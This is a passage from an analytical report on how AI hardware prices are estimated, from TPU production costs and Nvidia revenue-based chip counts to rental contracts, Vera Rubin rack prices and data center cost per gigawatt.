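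The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For the low estimate of $2,203 and the high estimate of $12,119, it is $5,167, which the paper prints as $5,176, perhaps with two digits swapped. An ordinary average would be $7,161. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice when estimates may be off by a factor in either direction, since it differs from both estimates by the same factor, 2.35. But this choice isn't based on anything specific to TPUs, and the true cost could be anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if either is wrong.

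The date adjustment is also questionable. It assumes smooth progress, but new chips arrive about every two years. From the V100 to the A100, 16-bit speed per dollar improved by about 35% a year, close to the assumed trend. From the A100 at $15,000 to the H100 at its release price of $34,000, it improved by only about 15% a year. At 15% a year, the adjustment would be 1.19, and the low estimate would fall from $2,203 to about $1,770. Cottier and colleagues also based their trend on 32-bit speed per dollar of selling price, but applied it to a production cost. Selling prices and production costs can diverge whenever Nvidia changes its margin.

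Epoch AI later priced the parts of each TPU and added a margin for Broadcom, the chip company that arranges production and sells the finished TPUs to Google. It estimates that a TPU v4 costs $1,100 to $1,500 to produce and that Google pays $2,700 to $4,500, with a median of $3,400. The geometric mean from Cottier and colleagues is about 50% above that median and above the top of the range. Part of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues also wanted to reflect the cost of developing the chip, and Broadcom's price doesn't include Google's own design work.

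Most of the error, however, comes from the low estimate. A value 2.35 times the production cost implies a gross margin of 57%, and Epoch AI thinks Broadcom's is around 60%. The margin implied by the mean was therefore nearly right, but the production cost was too high.

The chip-to-server factor probably explains the discrepancy. Cottier and colleagues derived it from selling prices but applied it to a production cost. Nvidia earns much of its profit on the GPU, so the GPU makes up a smaller share of a server's production cost than of its selling price. Dividing by the factor gave a production cost of $5,346 for an H100. Epoch AI estimates only $3,480 for the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed and has more memory. Using that figure instead gives a production cost of about $1,400 for the TPU v4, which is within Epoch AI's range.

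The agreement on margin was partly luck, and it wouldn't hold for a company with a different supply arrangement. Amazon designs its Trainium chips largely in-house. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, costs Amazon about $4,000. Scaling the H100's price of $20,000 or more by relative speed would give over $13,000. Differences between generations matter too. The method of Cottier and colleagues gives between $5,000 and $5,500 for each of the first four TPU generations. Epoch AI's medians for more recent TPUs range from $2,700 for the v5e, a small chip for running finished models, to $12,000 for the v7.

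The problem with multiples recurs when scaling up from a TPU to a cluster of TPUs. Cottier and colleagues apply the factors of 1.64 and 1.23 here too, though they say they are unsure about it. For a $3,400 chip, a factor of 1.64 leaves about $2,200 for its share of the rest of the server, against $9,900 per GPU in the DGX A100. Some of that saving is real because Google avoids Nvidia's markup on the server, but a cheaper chip doesn't make the CPUs, memory or power supplies cheaper. Their 90% interval for TPU clusters runs from a fifth of the estimate to four times it.

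## How is a price worked out from revenue, orders and contracts?

Nvidia is a listed company and has to publish its revenue, which gives another way to work out its prices. Revenue from a product is its average selling price times the number of units sold, so any two of these numbers give the third. If a company earns $10 billion from a chip with an estimated average price of $25,000, it should have sold about 400,000 of them. If it later discloses that it sold 500,000, the average price was $20,000.

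Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, applies this relation to most of the world's AI chips. It is mainly meant to count chips, so it usually takes prices as an input. Where a company discloses how many chips it sold, the same calculation can be used to check the price.

### Nvidia

Every quarter Nvidia splits its data center revenue into networking and "compute". Compute covers GPUs, the CPUs and links sold with them, and a little software and cloud service. It brought in $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next fiscal year, and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this compute revenue came from hardware.

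Nvidia doesn't consistently report how much revenue each chip brings in, so Epoch AI's researchers estimate it from what executives say on earnings calls. For example, executives said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the next quarter. The researchers then divide each chip's revenue by a range of prices taken from press reports and analysts.

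| Chip | Year | Assumed revenue per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| GB200 | – | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 | – | $38,000–49,000 |

At the GB200 prices, $11 billion corresponds to between 262,000 and 333,000 GPUs. These prices are mostly below the $43,000 per GPU that a hyperscaler pays for a GB200 rack, because they include only Nvidia's compute revenue. The rack's price also includes Nvidia's networking revenue and payments to the manufacturers that supply parts Nvidia doesn't make. Dividing compute revenue by $43,000 would therefore give too few GPUs.

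In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of the revenue, however, assigns about $126 billion to these chips. At $25,000 each, this would mean 5 million GPUs, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million. Some of the $126 billion may also have come from server parts, software or the L40, a less powerful data center GPU that the model leaves out. The evidence therefore supports an average price of $25,000 to $30,000 over three years of sales, but it can't show how far the price fell between the shortage of 2023 and 2025.

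Huang gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a package as a GPU, so the number comparable with other estimates is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer, at an average price of almost $40,000 if the midpoints of the assumed price ranges are used. Dividing the same revenue by 3 million lowers the average to about $34,000, and an analyst who mistakenly used the 6 million figure would get $17,000. The assumed prices may not be the only reason the model's count is lower. Its Hopper count is slightly too high, which suggests that some revenue assigned to Hopper came from Blackwell. Sales of cheaper Blackwell versions would also raise the Blackwell count.

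For a given revenue, a price that is 10% too high makes the unit count 9% too low. In January 2026 Epoch AI recorded that a mistake in the code had made its Nvidia model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than its researchers intended. Correcting the prices raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed. The researchers then increased their price assumptions slightly, which left the cumulative count almost the same as before the correction.

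That adjustment was reasonable, because a count from Nvidia's chief executive is better evidence than scattered reports of prices. But the model's total of 4.3 million Hopper GPUs is close to Huang's 4 million partly because of the adjustment. The Blackwell comparison, with its 15% gap, is a fairer test of the method.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD reports its Instinct accelerators and server CPUs together in one data center segment, so both the revenue and the price of the accelerators are uncertain. AMD has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI interpolates the other quarters. For the second quarter of 2025, it estimates that Instinct contributed 25% to 40% of the segment's $3.24 billion in revenue, or $0.8–1.3 billion.

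Prices are no more certain. The MI300X, AMD's main accelerator of 2024, sold for $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft reportedly paying about $10,000. If AMD had sold nothing else that year, $5 billion in revenue would correspond to between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. AMD hasn't disclosed a total that would narrow the range.

Google's spending on TPUs can be estimated from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that 65% to 70% of such revenue comes from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips, which puts accelerator revenue at $8–8.5 billion. The other main customer for accelerators was Meta, which reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, so Google's share was about $7–7.5 billion. For 2025, Epoch AI starts from $20 billion of AI chip revenue and attributes about $12 billion to TPUs. Google's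 capital expenditure grew by about 75% that year, and the same growth in TPU spending would give a similar $12–13 billion.

Epoch AI calculates the number of TPUs by dividing spending by the price per TPU, which it estimates from production cost and Broadcom's margin. The plausible range for that margin is 50% to 65%, and the price is more than 40% higher at the top of the range than at the bottom.

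The mix of TPU versions matters even more. Google pays an estimated $4,100 for a v6e and $12,000 for a v7, so $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6es or 1 million v7s. Google doesn't publish the mix, so Epoch AI infers it from launch dates, industry reporting and conversations with experts. An estimate of spending can be nearly right even when the estimate of computing capacity is far too high or low. When Epoch AI revised the mix and margins in January 2026, mainly to reflect faster switches to new versions, its estimates rose by 5% for the number of TPUs, 3% for their total cost and 36% for their computing capacity.

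Amazon doesn't report quarterly revenue from its Trainium chips, so researchers have to start by estimating how many there are. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It estimates that these were about half of all Trainium2s, which gives a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon said that a little over 1.4 million had "landed".

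The estimate was 1.8 times too high, and the true number lay outside the range. Epoch AI now puts the two campuses at just over 1 million chips at the end of 2025, about 74% of Amazon's total. The original count for the campuses was about 1.25 times too high, and assuming that they held half of Amazon's chips instead of three-quarters multiplied the error by another 1.4. At SemiAnalysis's estimated cost of $4,000 per chip, the correction reduces Amazon's implied spending on Trainium2 from $10 billion to $5.6 billion.

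Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, is unusual in reporting both revenue and units sold. In 2024 its data center segment earned 1.17 billion yuan, and the company sold about 38,900 chips of all kinds, which works out to about 30,000 yuan per chip. But around 13,900 of the chips were small ones for other devices, worth less than 500 yuan each. Without them, the average price of Cambricon's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, was about 46,600 yuan ($6,400), or 55% more. The same calculation for 2025 gives 58,800 yuan ($8,500). Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance, which accounted for most of the 2024 sales, had negotiated a steep discount.

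Most of the database's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 million chips has a range of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because of the reported revenue and Huang's disclosures, and least confident in its Trainium figures. That ranking fits the old method of counting chips from data centers. Amazon's disclosure has since reduced the uncertainty about Trainium2 to perhaps 10%, which probably leaves AMD's figures among the less certain ones. The totals for chip spending have no intervals, and they exclude servers, cluster networks and buildings.

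### Dividing an order by its chips

Using a single order avoids having to split revenue among products. Dividing the order's value by the number of chips gives a price per chip, but that price includes everything else in the order. For example, Reuters reported that servers with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for China, sold for 2 million yuan, or about $280,000, which is $35,000 per GPU. The other parts of an H100 server cost $9,400 per GPU. Subtracting that leaves about $25,600, at the low end of the $25,000 to $35,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the chip.

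The deduction is harder to make for a supercomputer. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, contains about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A chips. Epoch AI derives a price of $6,000 to $7,500 per chip from the machine's cost, or $267–334 million for all the chips. The contract also covers cabinets, networking, storage and cooling, and the price per chip depends on how much of the total an analyst assigns to them. Epoch AI's estimate is well below the price of the related MI300X, which might reflect a discount for a large public order or too large a deduction for the other equipment.

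Some of the largest orders can't be used to work out a unit price because the number of chips is missing. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing includes more than $160 billion of commitments for TPUs from Broadcom. At the $12,000 that Google pays for a v7, this would buy about 13 million chips. The factors from Cottier and colleagues imply that complete clusters cost roughly twice as much as their chips, so if the order is for clusters, it would cover fewer than 7 million. Anthropic may also pay Broadcom more than Google does, and later deliveries may be of newer TPUs at different prices.

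### Dividing a rental contract by its hours

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI developer xAI and its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a fee of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, reduced for the first two months. For up to $15 billion a year, Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

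An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, measured by peak speed with 8-bit numbers. It puts different chips on one scale, on which a GPU in a GB200 rack counts as 2.53. Since Anthropic pays for the capacity around the clock, the hourly rate is:

hourly rate = annual fee / (H100-equivalents × 8,760 hours)

With Colossus 1 alone, this gives $15 billion / (300,000 × 8,760) = $5.71. Anthropic's actual rate must be lower, because the fee also pays for capacity at Colossus 2. If that capacity were as large as Colossus 1, the rate would be half as much, $2.85. The actual rate can't be calculated without a figure for Colossus 2.

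SpaceX later disclosed most of the missing details. According to its amended prospectus, quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, an investor's newsletter, the deal covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across the two sites, which works out at $5.27 per GPU-hour. This is close to the $5.71 only by coincidence, since the $5.27 is per GPU of any kind and the $5.71 is per H100-equivalent.

Converting between GPUs and H100-equivalents requires knowing the mix of chips. The newsletter assumes that Colossus 1 has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 GPUs. The remaining 95,000 GPUs would then be at Colossus 2, where the chips are mainly GB200s and GB300s. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, they add 240,000. The total is then 540,000, and the rate is about $3.17. Anthropic announced that Colossus 1 has "over 220,000" GPUs, as quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If it has 220,000,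 another 10,000 GPUs would be at Colossus 2, and the rate would fall to $3.03.

Google signed a similar contract with SpaceX in June 2026, at $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. If these are all GB200s or GB300s, the two deals compare as follows:

| Calculation | Per GPU-hour | Per H100-equivalent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fee, Colossus 1 only | – | below $5.71 |
| Anthropic's fee, both sites | $5.27 | about $3.17 |
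| Google's fee | $11.46 | about $4.53 |

Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic does, but only about 43% more for the same peak performance, because more than half of the GPUs in Anthropic's deal are older and slower.

Anthropic's average rate also isn't enough to work out the rent for any one kind of chip, because different splits of the annual fee fit the contract. If every H100-equivalent costs the same, an H100 rents for $3.17 an hour and a GB200 GPU for $8.02. If Anthropic instead pays Google's rate of $11.46 an hour for its newer GPUs, they would take up about $12.6 billion of the annual fee, and the H100s and H200s would cost only about $1.40 an hour.

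The fee covers CPUs, storage, networking, buildings and electricity as well as chips. In June the contract let either side leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and customers usually pay more for a short commitment. SemiAnalysis reports that large amounts of capacity available soon sell at a huge premium, up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. But SpaceX may have been readier to accept a lower price because it had trouble using Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of delays and mismatched chips when the company tried to connect the site to its other data centers.

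Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium, but its apparent size depends heavily on how many H100-equivalent-hours the payment is divided by. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which uses the relation in reverse to estimate a lab's chip count from its cloud spending, assumes that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent-hour in 2024, with a median of $1.95. Rental prices rose by around 30% in 2026. Applying that increase to the median, and ignoring any change during 2025, gives $2.54. The rate of $3.17 is 25% higher than this, while the $5.71 calculated from Colossus 1 alone would be 125% higher.

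Contracts can also change after analysts have calculated a price from them. By October 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX had amended their agreements, and the fee was due to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expected that to happen in December. Dividing the new fee by the 325,000 GPUs in the June terms would give $13 per GPU-hour, but this would be misleading because the new fee doesn't cover the same capacity.

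An analyst also cannot work out the purchase price of hardware from its rent, because the same hardware could rent at very different rates. Google's fee comes to about $100,000 per GPU per year. Buying a GB200 GPU with its share of the rack, network, building, power and cooling costs $82,000, so SpaceX could recover that cost in about ten months, not counting electricity and staff. At the $4.00 hourly retail rate that SemiAnalysis gives for the GB200, it would take more than two years.

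## What do the systems of 2025 and 2026 cost, and why do estimates disagree?

A GB200 rack cost about $3 million in 2025. Prices given for the Vera Rubin rack, which began shipping in August 2026, range from $5 million to $9.1 million. For Rubin Ultra, the next generation, the highest figure is three times the lowest. Much of the disagreement comes from memory prices, which rose so much in 2026 that estimates depend on the month they were made. The figures also differ in what they include and whose price they describe.

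### Prices by rack

The GB300 NVL72 has the same layout as the GB200, but each GPU has 50% more memory. The Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps that layout with new GPUs and CPUs. Rubin Ultra racks will hold 144 GPUs in a new cabinet called Kyber, and each GPU will have twice as many compute dies as a Rubin GPU. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware expected these racks in the second half of 2028.

Most of the public figures are quotes or estimates by investment banks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimates. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, covers Bank of America's, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* lists the bank's figures for all four racks. 卜 itemises Bernstein's estimate for Vera Rubin in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article on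 the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Only *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from the newsletter Data Gravity, draws on actual purchases. Data Gravity reviewed recent purchase orders for GB300 racks and changed the figures slightly to keep the buyer anonymous.

| Rack | Price | Date | Source | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | $3.1 million | August 2025 | Patel and Nishball | Hyperscaler's price |
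| GB200 NVL72 | $3.4 million | Autumn 2025 | Bernstein | Estimate, computing hardware only |
| GB200 NVL72 | $2.8–3.4 million | March 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Quotes |
| GB300 NVL72 | about $4 million | Spring 2026 | Morgan Stanley | Estimate of a hyperscaler's cost |
| GB300 NVL72 | $4 million | July 2026 | Bank of America | Estimated average selling price |
| GB300 NVL72 | just under $5.0 million | August 2026 | Data Gravity | Purchase orders, small quantities |
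| GB300 NVL72 | $6–6.5 million | March 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Quotes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $5–7 million | March 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Quotes, with storage |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $6 million | July 2026 | Bank of America | Estimated average selling price |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $7.8 million | Spring 2026 | Morgan Stanley | Estimate of a hyperscaler's cost |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $9.1 million | June 2026 | Bernstein | Estimate at memory prices expected for 2027 |
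| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | $7–8.8 million | March 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Reports, before the chip's design was final |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | $21 million | July 2026 | Bank of America | Estimated average selling price |

The GB200 figures lie within about 20% of each other, and Huang's passing remark about $3 million is consistent with them. The GB300 is harder to price. The purchase orders are the best evidence of what a small buyer pays, and a hyperscaler should pay less, so $5 million for a small buyer is compatible with $4 million for a hyperscaler. The quotes of $6 million or more look too high for the rack alone, but they may have covered more than that, since Data Gravity puts the cost at about $5.7 million once the buyer has installed and connected the rack in an existing data center.

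In these orders, compute trays make up about 87% of the price. The 72 GPUs inside them cost about $3.4 million, or $47,000 each, and Nvidia's products as a whole account for more than 92% of the price. Power equipment, cooling plates, steel, cabling and assembly together cost less than $0.4 million, so even hard negotiation over those parts will save a buyer little.

At $69,000 per GPU for the whole rack, everything other than the GPUs costs about $22,000 per GPU. In earlier systems it cost $8,000 to $10,000, so adding that amount to a chip's price would now underestimate the total. The error would be larger for Vera Rubin, because Morgan Stanley's estimate puts the GPU at $55,000 and leaves about $53,000 per GPU for the rest of the rack.

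The low estimates for Rubin Ultra are hard to believe. At $7 million to $8.8 million per rack, each GPU would cost $49,000 to $61,000, including its share of the rack's other components. Yet Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers to pay $55,000 for just an ordinary Rubin GPU, which has half as many compute dies and half as much memory. Bank of America's $21 million estimate works out to $146,000 per GPU, or about $36,000 per compute die. That is slightly below the $42,000 per die implied by the bank's $6 million estimate for Vera Rubin. The $21 million estimate fits the design better, although nobody has yet bought such a rack.

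### Morgan Stanley and Bernstein on Vera Rubin

PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* gives Morgan Stanley's total to the dollar, which is more precise than an outside estimate can support. Both banks list what the buyer pays, so their estimates can be compared item by item.

| Item | Morgan Stanley | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs at $55,000 | $3.96 million | $3.96 million |
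| 36 CPUs at $5,000 | $0.18 million | $0.18 million |
| Memory and storage | $2.00 million | $3.17 million |
| Everything else | $1.66 million | $1.79 million |
| Total | $7.80 million | $9.1 million |

The banks agree on the processors and nearly agree on everything else. Bernstein's last item includes about $1.27 million for networking, $0.16 million for cooling and $0.15 million for power equipment. Morgan Stanley puts cooling inside the rack at about $0.056 million, according to Data Gravity. The difference in cooling estimates could account for most of the $0.13 million difference in the last row, if both banks count the same equipment.

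Memory and storage account for the other $1.17 million. Bernstein's estimate for them consists of $1.09 million for the GPUs' HBM4, $0.80 million for the CPUs' memory and $1.28 million for storage. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein thinks the lower estimate rests on "stale memory prices". HBM4 cost about $16.60 per gigabyte when Bernstein wrote in June 2026. Bernstein expects the price to be $53 in 2027, when Nvidia will be shipping the racks in volume, and expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers.

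Each of the 72 GPUs has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, so a rack has 20,736 gigabytes, or 20.7 terabytes:

- at $16.60 per gigabyte: 20,736 × $16.60 = $0.34 million
- at $53 per gigabyte: 20,736 × $53 = $1.10 million

The higher HBM4 price adds about $0.75 million per rack. At the lower price, Bernstein's total would be about $8.35 million, still $0.55 million above Morgan Stanley's. If Morgan Stanley's $2.00 million includes HBM4 at the lower price, it leaves $1.66 million for CPU memory and storage, compared with Bernstein's $2.08 million. The banks would then also disagree about CPU memory and storage prices.

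Zafar, however, doubts that Morgan Stanley's $2.00 million includes HBM. If it doesn't, it is close to Bernstein's $2.08 million for CPU memory and storage, and nearly the whole gap comes from the $1.09 million that Bernstein adds for HBM. But Nvidia sells each GPU with its HBM in the package. If the $55,000 per GPU includes that HBM, Bernstein has counted it twice, and its estimate for the rack should be about $8.0 million. Bernstein's total of $9.1 million doesn't need this correction if Nvidia charges for the memory separately.

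The published figures don't settle whether Morgan Stanley's memory estimate includes HBM. Morgan Stanley says memory costs 435% more than in the GB300 rack, which implies about $374,000 of memory in a GB300 rack. (The Tom's Hardware headline gives 485%, but the article and PC Gamer both give 435%.) Bank of America puts the GB300's HBM alone at $317,000, and 17 terabytes of CPU memory at $8 per gigabyte would add $136,000, for a total of $453,000. The $374,000 is somewhat too low to cover both at those prices. But if it covers only the CPU memory, the price would be $22 per gigabyte, far above the $8 that SemiAnalysis estimates Nvidia paid in early 2026.

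CPU memory is a smaller source of uncertainty. A Vera Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of it, about three times as much as a GB200 rack. At $8 per gigabyte, that memory would cost $0.43 million. Bernstein's estimate of $0.80 million implies a price of almost $15 per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for ordinary server memory were already $12 to $16 per gigabyte, and the modules Nvidia uses are more expensive to make, so Bernstein's figure is plausible even if prices don't rise further.

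Bank of America's July estimate uses HBM prices of $18.40 per gigabyte for Vera Rubin and $18.49 for Rubin Ultra, rather than Bernstein's forecast. At $18.40, the memory in a Vera Rubin rack costs $382,000. The choice of price matters more for a Rubin Ultra rack, which will have four times as much HBM. Its memory costs $1.5 million at $18.49 per gigabyte and would cost $4.4 million at $53.

### Storage, warranty and the sales channel

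Flash storage was a negligible part of the cost of a GB200 rack. In autumn 2025 Bernstein put storage at 1% to 1.5% of all data center spending, or less than $90,000 for each rack. Vera Rubin racks come with $1 million or more of flash. According to 卜, Bernstein also found that flash memory cost 11.3 times as much in May 2026 as at its low point in April 2023.

Storage doesn't make a rack do arithmetic any faster, so including it in the price lowers the estimate of computation per dollar. Without storage, Bernstein's price is 14% lower. What the price includes also affects comparisons between generations. Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million is 2.5 times the $3.1 million for a bare GB200 rack, but only twice the $3.9 million for one with networking and storage. Bernstein's price also includes about $0.2 million for Spectrum-X switches, Nvidia's Ethernet switches for linking racks, which other rack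 prices may leave out.

Prices also depend on the warranty and the seller. Data Gravity's purchase orders for GB300 racks include a three-year warranty, which some Vera Rubin quotes leave out. But the buyer collects the racks at the supplier's loading dock and pays for transport.

Server makers' margins are probably too small to explain large differences in price. Tom's Hardware reports that these companies struggle to keep a margin of 10% on machines that cost millions, while the small buyer's price of $5 million for a GB300 is 25% above Morgan Stanley's estimate for a hyperscaler. Nvidia's discounts for large orders could explain the rest of the gap, as could the rise in memory prices between spring and August. Morgan Stanley's estimate may also be too low.

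### Price increases for 2027

Nvidia's statements support Bernstein on the direction of prices. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year". Kress forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. She expected it to recover to 72–73% over the following fiscal year, as price increases took effect from the first quarter.

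A margin above 72% suggests that Nvidia plans to raise prices by more than the extra cost of memory. Suppose its revenue from a rack is $6 million and its margin is 75%, so the rack costs $1.5 million to produce. An extra $0.75 million of HBM raises that cost to $2.25 million. If Nvidia added only $0.75 million to the price, its margin would fall to 67%. To keep a margin of 72.5%, it would have to charge about $8.2 million, an increase of $2.2 million. The actual increase could be smaller, because the forecast covers all of Nvidia's products and some contain much less memory. Still, Bernstein's method of adding the memory's market price could understate what a customer pays.

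The increase had not yet reduced profits much by the autumn. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin for August to October as 74.9%, compared with the 74% that Kress had forecast. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of that quarter's revenue. That figure doesn't give a price per rack without a count of racks. It would correspond to about 3,300 racks at $6 million each or 2,200 at $9.1 million.

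Forecasts for 2027 give a rough check. The investment bank Nomura expects Nvidia's partners to deliver 60,000 NVL72 racks in 2026 and 75,000 in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*, 2026). Deliveries would rise by 25%, while Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that covers most of 2027. If racks kept the same share of revenue, each would bring in about 40% more, the same increase as going from a GB300 at $5 million to a Vera Rubin at $7 million. That share may well change, though, since Nvidia also expects its CPU revenue to more than double.

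### From the rack to the gigawatt

Bernstein converts its Vera Rubin rack price into a cost per gigawatt by assuming that each rack draws 220 kilowatts and that racks use about 78% of a site's electricity. Cooling and other equipment use the rest.

- 1,000,000 kilowatts × 78% / 220 kilowatts = about 3,550 racks (Bernstein's figure is 3,557)
- 3,557 racks × $9.1 million = about $32 billion
- $32 billion + $15 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling equipment = about $47 billion

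The total would be $43 billion with Morgan Stanley's rack price and $36 billion with Bank of America's. The choice of rack price therefore changes the estimated cost of a gigawatt by up to $11 billion.

In Bernstein's autumn 2025 estimate of $35 billion for GB200 systems, the facility already accounted for nearly $15 billion, so almost all of the increase comes from the racks. Each rack now draws more power, so a gigawatt supports fewer racks, holding about 256,000 GPUs, down from 425,000. The facility's cost per rack has therefore risen from $2.5 million to $4.2 million. A Vera Rubin GPU with its share of the rack and facility costs about $185,000, compared with $82,000 for a GB200 GPU, but does several times as much computation.

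The $47 billion figure has also circulated as an estimate by Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of Nvidia's systems. Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, attributes it to the company's chairman, Young Liu. But Liu was probably repeating Bernstein's estimate rather than making a second one, because his other numbers match Bernstein's too: 3,557 racks, $9.1 million per rack, $1.3 billion a year for electricity, and depreciation at six times the cost of electricity. Two separate calculations would be unlikely to arrive at exactly 3,557 racks. Foxconn knows what the racks sell for, so Liu's use of the figure is weak evidence that it is reasonable.

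Other estimates look further apart than they are because some divide cost by the power of the servers alone and others by the power of the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI puts the cost per gigawatt of total site power closer to $30 billion, though dividing $44 billion by 1.3, its typical ratio of site power to server power, gives about $34 billion. That is almost the same as Bernstein's $35 billion from the same autumn.

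| Estimate | Per gigawatt of site power | Per gigawatt of server power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $30–34 billion | $44 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200, autumn 2025 | $35 billion | about $48 billion |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin, June 2026 | $47 billion | about $60 billion |

Nvidia's figures fit the server-power column better than the site-power column. In August 2026 Huang said that the cost of a gigawatt had risen from about $30 billion five years earlier to $60 billion. He and Kress put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. A gigawatt of server power would run about 8,100 Blackwell GB200 racks at 124 kilowatts each, which would cost $25 billion at $3.1 million per rack. A gigawatt of site power would run only 5,900 of these racks, which would cost $18 billion. A gigawatt of server power would run 4,545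 Vera Rubin racks, which would cost $35 billion at Morgan Stanley's price per rack and $41 billion at Bernstein's.

Kress also said that a 4.25-gigawatt campus planned for Portsmouth, Ohio, could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. That is 204 kilowatts for each rack of 72 GPUs, close to the 220 kilowatts that Bernstein assumes for the rack alone. This doesn't prove which definition Nvidia uses, and its $40 billion includes products outside the rack, such as networking and the Groq processors it sells for running finished models. But if Nvidia means server power, its $60 billion and Bernstein's $47 billion are nearly the same estimate.

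The definition may also explain much of the gap in 2025 between Bernstein's $35 billion and Nvidia's $50–60 billion. Bernstein's figure becomes $48 billion when converted to server power, only slightly below Nvidia's range. Huang's rounder figures still vary. At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, he said that a gigawatt data center might cost $50 billion, according to 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026). In the same speech, he gave $40 billion as an example of what such a data center might earn its operator in a year, which is unrelated to Nvidia's $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt.

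Rack prices are much harder to find for AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips than for Nvidia's systems, so comparisons usually rely on the cost per gigawatt. AMD and Broadcom have put their potential revenue at roughly $15–20 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. That is below Nvidia's $25 billion for Blackwell, but it excludes the cost of the building and other companies' equipment.

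Bernstein estimated in the same analysis that custom chips such as TPUs would lower the total cost of a data center by about 19%. Nvidia's GPUs made up 39% of spending, of which 29 percentage points were Nvidia's gross profit and 10 were production costs. If a supplier with a 50% gross margin sold chips with the same production costs, they would take up 20 percentage points of the original spending instead of 39, a saving of 19. The estimate assumes that custom chips cost as much to produce as Nvidia's and need the same building, power and networking, so it measures the effect of a lower margin and doesn't account for how much computation the chips deliver.

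## How much more computation does a dollar buy with each generation?

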